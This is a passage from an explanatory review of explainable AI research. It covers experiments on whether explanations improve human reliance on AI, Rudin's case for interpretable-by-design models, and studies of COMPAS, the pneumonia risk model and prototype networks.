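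Zhang and colleagues then showed nine more people a SHAP chart of how much each attribute contributed to the AI's prediction. These people switched at about the same rate whether or not the AI was confident, as did people given no extra information. Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit, though the difference between this group and the people shown confidence scores was statistically significant.

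Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran a larger comparison with 300 people. Half predicted people's incomes from census data, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In each group, a third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction along with a short rule that was enough to determine it, such as a combination of two or three attributes. Seeing the AI's predictions improved accuracy on the census task, but adding the rules brought no significant further gain. Neither the predictions nor the rules helped on the reoffending task.

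Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of where it failed, but seeing the rules did not improve that sense. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help did better than the AI. Ten of them saw only the prediction, and four also saw the rule.

On the census task, people with explanations did better than people working alone. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the group who saw only the AI's predictions, they would have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

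### When explanations only make people agree more

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in eight earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. The table gives four of the eight, including the two experiments on apartment prices and incomes.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
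|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Predicting income | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Pricing apartments | off by 331,000 dollars | off by 200,000 dollars | off by 232,000 dollars |

A little algebra shows why such results say little about judgement. In a task with two possible answers, suppose the AI is right on a share $q$ of cases, and the person follows a share $r$ of its right advice and a share $w$ of its wrong advice. The person's accuracy is

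$$q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

If an explanation raises both $r$ and $w$ by the same amount $d$, accuracy changes by $(2q-1)\,d$. With the hotel-review AI, which is right 87 per cent of the time, a ten-point rise in agreement adds 7.4 points of accuracy, even though the person has become no better at telling good advice from bad.

To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. A control group worked without the AI. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words that LIME highlighted as influential or a phrase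 chosen by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument.

People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were more accurate on all three tasks than either the AI or people working alone. On the beer reviews they got 89 per cent right, against 84 for the AI and 82 for people working alone. People who were also shown highlighted words got 88 per cent. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the tasks.

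The overall scores combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. People without explanations scored 89 per cent overall, so they must already have followed at least 87 per cent of the AI's correct advice. Explanations therefore had little room to raise accuracy on those 42 reviews and more room to lower it on the other eight.

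Explanations made of phrases that a researcher had picked by hand did no better than LIME's. Still, when the interface combined hand-picked phrases with a rule for when to show both sides, 70 per cent of people judging beer reviews said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well as for the AI's recommendation. As they had hoped, people agreed less with doubtful recommendations, but accuracy did not rise, since a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

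For the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's results by about 5 per cent on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's errors were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues think participants who noticed the errors became warier.

### Data scientists and their charts

Lay people might lack the training to use an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company, who should have had that training. They gave each one a model of census incomes and one of two common tools for understanding it. One tool produced SHAP charts. The other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can read the model directly from its curves.

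The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

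Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. No more than 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts measured, and about half did not understand it at all. Some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying the model.

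Two findings are more encouraging. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and they doubted the model more when the charts were nonsense. People with more experience of machine learning also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Some people can clearly use these tools as intended, but they were a minority even in this group.

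### Why people accept explained mistakes

Overload accounts for the apartment results, but less easily for the others, where the explanation was a few highlighted words. There, the presence of an explanation may matter more than its content. Several of the data scientists trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, and one said that such a tool "must be doing something right". In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos describe a general version of this habit, in which people rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a rough rule about when to follow the AI. If an explanation makes the AI look competent, it changes that rule, and people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

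The other proposed cause of over-reliance is the effort of checking an AI's answer. An explanation doesn't reduce that effort if it is as hard to check as the original problem. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. On this view, over-reliance is often a reasonable choice for someone who has little to gain from doing better.

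The phone-call rule gives the same result. If an explanation cut the cost of a reliable check from 2 to 0.5, the invoice clerk should check every verdict less than 99 per cent likely to be right, rather than only those below 96 per cent. If the cost stayed at 2, the clerk should check the same verdicts as before, however detailed the explanation.

### Making people think first, or making checks cheap

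Buçinca and colleagues tested three interfaces meant to interrupt the habit of quickly agreeing with an AI. One showed the AI's suggestion only on request, one made people decide before seeing it, and one made them wait for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary interfaces that showed explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

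Thinking first does not necessarily make an explanation informative, though. In the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants also answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they still got no usable information from the SHAP charts.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the second remedy in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion alone. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make checking easier.

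Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found both outcomes with plain-language explanations. In their first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the figure that completes a grid. They answered first on their own, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either text from a language model or a heat map.

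| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. When a student had at first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the student was right 34 per cent of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

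A second experiment gave 100 students harder puzzles, with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Students working alone got 24.6 per cent right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, depending on what else was on the screen, but the differences between types of support were not significant. Cohen and colleagues later calculated from the same answers that 69.5 per cent would have been right if the system had settled the puzzles where the AI clearly preferred one option and left the rest to the student. This combination still needs its own test.

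The third experiment used LSAT questions and ChatGPT-5, with 80 students split equally among four conditions. The researchers chose ten questions, six of which the model had answered correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
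| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here, people who saw the model's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as the argument for interpretability predicts. Only this group did better than the AI's own 60 per cent. They scored 24 points higher than people who saw only the answer, with 16 points coming from following right answers and 8 from correcting wrong ones. They still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. The probabilities didn't help, because the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong option.

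Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked because an LSAT question and its explanation are both arguments in words, so a reader can compare them step by step. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a person must turn the words back into shapes. This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. But the two tasks also differed in the AI and in the quality of the explanations, and each condition had only 20 students. The students could also judge the argument on the page without knowing how ChatGPT-5 had reached its answer, so the argument might help them even if it did not describe the model's computation.

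### Experts who learn which AI to trust

The participants in these experiments used an AI once, often on an unfamiliar task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments with 16 AI agents as possible teammates. For some questions, teams had to decide in advance whether to let an agent answer by itself or mute it. For others, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

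The players were right 42.8 per cent of the time before they saw the agents' answers and 81.7 per cent afterwards. Choosing one of the two agents at random would have given 59.4 per cent, and always choosing the better one 77.6 per cent. Teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a right answer from an agent, and gave up a right answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent of cases. But when the players were wrong and one agent agreed with them, they ignored the other agent's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

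An observer with quiz experience noted the reasons players gave as they discussed their answers. Players usually revised an answer because the agents agreed (54.8 per cent of decisions) or because of something they knew themselves (35.0 per cent). They relied on an explanation in 4.4 per cent of decisions and on a confidence score in 2.2 per cent. Confidence scores deserved little weight, because the agents had different makers and their scores were not comparable. Decisions based on the scores were right about half the time.

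Gor and colleagues also examined which features of an explanation predicted a right answer and which predicted the players' choices. Explanations that a language model judged to be coherently reasoned and to show an understanding of the question were more likely to accompany right answers. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question. References to specific evidence in the question were the only feature among the strongest predictors of both right answers and players' choices. Players gave up wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an explanation cited such evidence.

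This result casts doubt on the claim that people can recognise bad reasoning, because the players were experts on the material and still judged explanations largely by superficial signs. However, the comparison is observational, and agents that cite evidence may simply be better agents.

The players made good use of the agents' records. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents, and those teams captured 79 per cent of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. However, they made 73 per cent of their muting decisions later than they should have. When two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1 to 75.0 per cent over the rounds. Most of this looks like extrinsic trust, which comes from watching what an agent does.

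Lay participants learned less from experience in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, in which they rated an AI's predictions without finding out afterwards which were right. Everyone saw the same panel, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, while others saw predictions the AI was confident about, predictions it was unconfident about, or one of each. The group that saw one of each also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction for the same lesion.

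Telling people about this weakness affected only their ratings of individual cases, and did so inconsistently. On average, the set of 15 cases a person saw explained 31 per cent of the variation in how far those ratings were from the AI's actual performance, and what they had learned beforehand explained about another 3 per cent. Their ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The study recorded stated trust, not whether anyone acted on a prediction, so it cannot show how much a warning would change reliance.

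### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either partner where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to the average result.

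An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) compared explanations with predictions alone more directly. People with explanations did better than people without any AI, but no better than people who saw only its predictions. Alufaisan and colleagues found the same pattern in a single experiment.

An average near zero can hide large effects on reliance. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and a meta-analysis that recorded only overall accuracy would have found no effect. Most of the experiments behind these averages also used older systems and short tasks with crowd workers, and few used explanations that a person could check as easily as an argument about an LSAT question.

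In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to earn users' trust with post-hoc explanations of opaque models, and that qualified experts should instead verify and certify how well the models perform. They add that most explanation systems offer only shallow explanations, such as lists of surface features, so the poor record of explanations may be partly due to the tools. Their criticism does not extend to models that are interpretable by design.

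The apartment experiments suggest that such models can have the same problem with users. The weights participants saw were the model itself, so the explanation was completely faithful, but it still didn't help them.

### Where the argument breaks down

These experiments do not cast doubt on the first two of the argument's five steps, that test scores omit things that matter and that a model's errors depend on how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relied on the second step when they designed the apartments that participants misjudged, because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice extra bathrooms.

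The third step, that an explanation shows people how a model reaches its answers, holds for a model with two weights but often fails for the charts that professionals use. About half of the professionals Kaur and colleagues surveyed could not say what the charts displayed. The evidence against the fourth step is stronger. Most people know that a third bathroom does not add 350,000 dollars to the price of a one-bedroom apartment, but participants who could see that the model gave it that weight did not apply what they knew.

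The experiments most undermine the fifth step, the claim that people rely on a model less where its reasoning is bad and more where it is good. Explanations often made people rely on it more in both cases. The LSAT result shows that the step can hold when people are able to check the reasoning. But understanding the model isn't enough to guarantee it, although the argument usually presents the step as if it were.

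The researchers who found the flaw in the apartment model had time to study its weights and look for cases where they would mislead, while participants were pricing one apartment at a time. Understanding a model may therefore be more useful to someone who examines it beforehand than to someone who consults it case by case. In the fourth experiment, for example, people who understood the model decided where a red warning should appear, and participants who had never seen the weights could act on it.

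## Why is this need used to argue for models that are interpretable by design?

The researchers could read the apartment model's weights directly, but to examine a large neural network they would have needed a post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations are not good enough when a wrong decision can badly harm someone, and that developers should build models people can read directly.

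*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make its reasoning easier for people to understand. The right constraints differ by field. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

Rudin and colleagues claim only that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and the decision may be to reject the model. The apartment experiments do not contradict this, because people who saw the weights had the chance to make that decision, though many made it badly.

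The argument that models should be interpretable by design needs two claims beyond the claim that understanding helps. The first is that post-hoc explanations of black boxes are unreliable. If they were reliable, a black box with an explanation would do just as well. The second is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes. If they were much less accurate, a hospital might reasonably choose the black box and rely on its test record. Rudin and colleagues exempt from this argument low-stakes decisions, such as advertising, and tasks where a person can check and correct the output, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

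### An explanation that is right nine times in ten

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a simpler model that imitates a black box. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Rudin concludes that a user who cannot know whether an explanation is correct cannot know whether to trust either the explanation or the model.

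Suppose a short rule reproduces the invoice model's verdict on 900 of 1,000 invoices. The clerk can identify the 100 invoices the rule fails to explain by comparing its result with the model's verdict on each invoice. But those 100 may be the ones that matter. Even with 90 per cent agreement overall, the rule could match the model on all 800 invoices from familiar suppliers but on only 100 of the 200 from new ones, which is no better than tossing a coin.

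The other 900 invoices are a harder problem, because the rule may reach the same verdict as the model in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend only on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. Rudin would therefore call simple models fitted to another model's output "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

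Even a partly faithful summary can help someone look for flaws by suggesting what to test. Rudin comes close to granting this when discussing a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment. Rudin writes that developers with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have noticed. The fidelity argument is therefore much stronger against using explanations to approve a model or settle a single case than against using them to look for faults. It also does not address trust based on a model's record, which does not depend on any explanation.

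### Explanations that hide the reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could lead people to accept a model they would reject if they saw the model itself. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. All of the students said it should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

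The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two facts the students wanted. It was 83 per cent accurate on test data. They also built three explanations of the model, each of which matched its predictions at least 97 per cent of the time. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

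| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large. The deception was possible because other facts about the defendants correlated with race and gender, so rules that omitted those two could still reproduce the model's output.

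Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead even when it agrees perfectly with the model. If two measurements always have the same value in the data, a model that checks whether one is above zero will always agree on that data with an explanation that checks the other. The two will disagree only when the measurements differ, as they might under distribution shift.

The students who saw the model itself mostly rejected it, as one would expect from Rudin's argument, but so did those who saw the explanation that mentioned race and gender. Post-hoc explanations can therefore be as informative as the model, but users cannot tell whether the one they have is informative or misleading. Letting people ask questions may help. When six other students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted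 it. The researchers set out to mislead, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary explanations mislead by accident.

### Making readability part of training

Rudin and colleagues put the demand for readability into the problem that a learning algorithm solves:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

subject to $\text{InterpretabilityConstraint}(f)$. Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models to choose from, $z_i$ is one of $n$ training examples, and the loss measures how badly the model does on it. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to read, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for simplicity. The constraint is a rule the model may not break, such as that predicted risk must never fall as a disease gets worse.

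For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answer. With $C = 0.01$, an extra leaf improves the score only if it reduces the training error by more than one percentage point. Rudin and colleagues compare two trees trained on the same classic dataset. CART, an algorithm from 1984, picks one split at a time and never revises earlier splits. Its tree had 16 leaves and 75.7 per cent training accuracy, which scores 0.243 + 0.16 = 0.403 on the formula. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the best whole tree, reached 81.1 per cent with nine leaves, which scores 0.189 + 0.09 = 0.279. GOSDT's tree was also more accurate on test data, at 73.2 per cent against 69.4.

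A comparison that finds decision trees inaccurate may therefore have included only trees built with an old method. Better search methods take more computing, though. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly optimise for small, simple structures took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

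### How a reader finds the flaw in a pneumonia model

When the outcome is yes or no, the curves of a generalised additive model add up to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$. If every curve is a straight line, this is logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes/no outcomes.

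In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They wanted to predict who was at high risk, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A doctor can follow the entire calculation, which starts from a baseline score of about −2.2, equivalent to a risk of 10 per cent. The age curve adds about 0.35 for patients over 85 and subtracts about 0.25 for those under 50. If nothing else changes the score, an 88-year-old has a predicted risk of about 14 per cent and a 40-year-old about 8 per cent. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the older patient's risk to about 30 per cent or more.

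The same doctor would also see that the graph for asthma lies below zero, so having asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would deny patients with asthma the care that had kept earlier ones alive. Testing on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too, so the asthma pattern would improve the model's score.

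Researchers first found this pattern in a mid-1990s project in which neural networks made the most accurate predictions. They noticed it only because they were also testing a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered risk. They knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but not what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression, a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

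The additive model of 2015 showed that their caution was justified. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. The rule-writing system had missed the chest-pain pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk at a meeting of AAAS, the American science association, says the 1990s network had probably learned that pattern without anyone knowing. Unlike the flaws in the tests of LIME, these were not planted by researchers, and nobody had suspected the ones found in 2015. The case is probably the best evidence that a readable model can expose a danger that testing would miss.

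An expert who repairs the model can set the asthma term to zero or higher, but has to judge how high, because the records contain little information about how asthma patients fare without intensive care. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in lecture slides, calls the original model correct for health insurers, who need to predict what happens to patients under existing care. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the model can fulfil the insurer's contract but not the hospital's.

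### Four lines against 130 questions

A rule list is a short series of if-then statements, of which the first that applies gives the prediction. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list with the best balance of accuracy and length. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this one, which Rudin reprints:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
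2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares it with rule lists on the same records. Averaged over ten test sets, the rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between test sets.

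A judge who reads the four lines knows that the prediction ignores how serious the present charge is, and can allow for that separately. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, and the court's instructions tell judges to combine the score with the crime themselves, but many judges may not know that the score omits it. A judge who assumed the score included it would give too little weight to a violent charge.

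Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of a data-entry error. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, about 73 per cent of 130-question forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms that ask only for age, sex and number of prior offences.

The rule list is still wrong for about one person in three. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones, although its rules never mention race. The law students in the bail experiment judged models mainly by whether race and gender appeared in them, and students who judged this list the same way would miss the disparity in its errors. To find it, they would have to count the errors by race, which they could also do for a black box. COMPAS is also an odd example of a model too complex to understand. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would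 be interpretable if its owner published it, so courts could get much of the benefit through disclosure alone.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. The DARPA announcement that launched the explainable AI programme illustrated the trade-off with a chart that had no data behind it and no units on its axes. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why simple models should often be enough. The Rashomon effect, named by the statistician Leo Breiman, is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

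1. In many problems the outcome is partly random. Two borrowers with identical records may not both repay.
2. A very flexible model fits some of this randomness and does worse on new cases, so developers have to restrict themselves to simpler ones.
3. Many of the remaining models then perform about equally well.
4. Simple functions can usually come close to complicated ones, so some of these good models are likely to be simple.

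A bound in Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, illustrates the second step. With probability $1-\delta$, the error on new cases exceeds the error on $n$ training cases by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of models the algorithm could have chosen. With 10,000 training cases and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the limit is about 3 percentage points for a choice among a million models and about 11 points for a choice among $10^{100}$. The bound assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it offers no protection against distribution shift.

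Rudin accepts that the argument does not apply in the same way to images and language, where complex neural networks dominate and the answer is seldom random (a photograph of a chair always contains a chair). But Rudin and colleagues say that networks built to be interpretable can match black boxes on image benchmarks.

For tabular data, the pneumonia study supports Rudin's argument. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for both tasks. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not.

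| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with some pairs of inputs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a small decision tree that is right about 72 per cent of the time on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, about as often as the best black boxes. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers believed no interpretable model could be as accurate. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated newer additive models, and Billa and colleagues describe its results as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

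Black-box models have improved since then. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that over the previous year tabular foundation models became the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so that they can make predictions for a new one without further training. TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of about 91 per cent (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives ratings on 51 datasets of 1,883 for the best foundation model and 1,033 for the best linear one. That 850-point gap implies an expected win rate of about 99 per cent for the foundation model.

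These ratings count wins regardless of size, and a plain linear model is weaker than the additive models and optimised trees that Rudin recommends. *XNNTab* (2025) gives a better idea of the margins. It compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. The better of a logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets and trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

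Rudin's strongest claim, that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, now looks out of date. One of Rudin's own examples of a noisy problem is predicting whether a borrower will default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in the comparison, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Even if the margins are small, that result is too consistent to be a tie. Developers who want an interpretable model should therefore expect to give up some accuracy on many tabular datasets, usually not much, and should measure the loss on their own data.

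Benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they also leave out one way interpretability can raise accuracy. When Rudin helped predict electrical failures in New York City, performance differed by at most 1 per cent between algorithms on any one version of the data. Reading the models exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records had been produced, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

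### Being a tree is not enough

Lipton argues that no type of model is automatically interpretable, not even linear models, rule lists and trees, partly because they can be very large. The additive model for hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues did not try to examine them all, and instead showed the six that contributed most to each of three patients' risk. That may help a doctor with one patient, but the asthma flaw was found because someone could look through the whole model.

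A part of a model that looks meaningful can also mislead. Lipton points out that the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that their curves show what the model computes, not what causes death, and may change if a developer adds or removes an input.

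The Rashomon effect adds to this difficulty. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different algorithms can produce equally accurate additive models whose curves contradict each other. A doctor reassured by one of these models might have been alarmed by another. They also found that models using only a few inputs can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, so the simplest model is not always the safest.

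Modern additive models have a similar problem. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes that the surfaces leading methods produce for pairs of inputs are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative allows each pair only one simple, smooth bump. On six benchmarks it was about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to those that include pairs. This result supports Rudin's view of accuracy, but the irregular surfaces also mean that many models presented as readable were not.

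Rudin and colleagues would accept much of this, since they define interpretability by constraints suited to the field and warn that solving the penalised learning problem may still not produce a model readable enough to use. It is a bigger problem for the rules Rudin proposes for governments. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would settle the question of accuracy case by case. Either rule needs a test of interpretability, because a company could otherwise comply with a model of 4,000 curves. Regulators could plant faults in a model's training data and see whether the intended readers find them, as Kaur and colleagues did with data scientists.

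## What do prototype and concept-bottleneck networks let a user check, and does the check hold?

Rudin's rule lists and additive models work on inputs people already understand, such as age or number of prior offences. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and nobody could judge a rule about the brightness of a single pixel. Researchers therefore build a readable stage into the middle of a neural network so that people can follow how it classifies images. A prototype network compares parts of the new image with parts of training images. A concept bottleneck network first scores named features, such as bone spurs, and then computes its answer from those scores. Both give the user something to inspect before accepting the output.

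### Matching patches to training photographs

Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They trained it to identify 200 bird species, and it classifies a new photograph in four steps.

1. An ordinary image-recognition network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds between 128 and 512 numbers that describe roughly one region of the picture.
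2. ProtoPNet compares the cells with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is a list of numbers copied from one cell of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it finds the closest cell and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

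In symbols, the score for prototype $p_j$ and the total for species $k$ are

$$s_j = \max_{z}\, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad t_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 cells, $w_{kj}$ is a weight, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the score finite. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores only 0.7.

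During training, two extra terms pull at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of its own species and push all its cells away from the prototypes of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so the network can display a piece of a real photograph next to each score.

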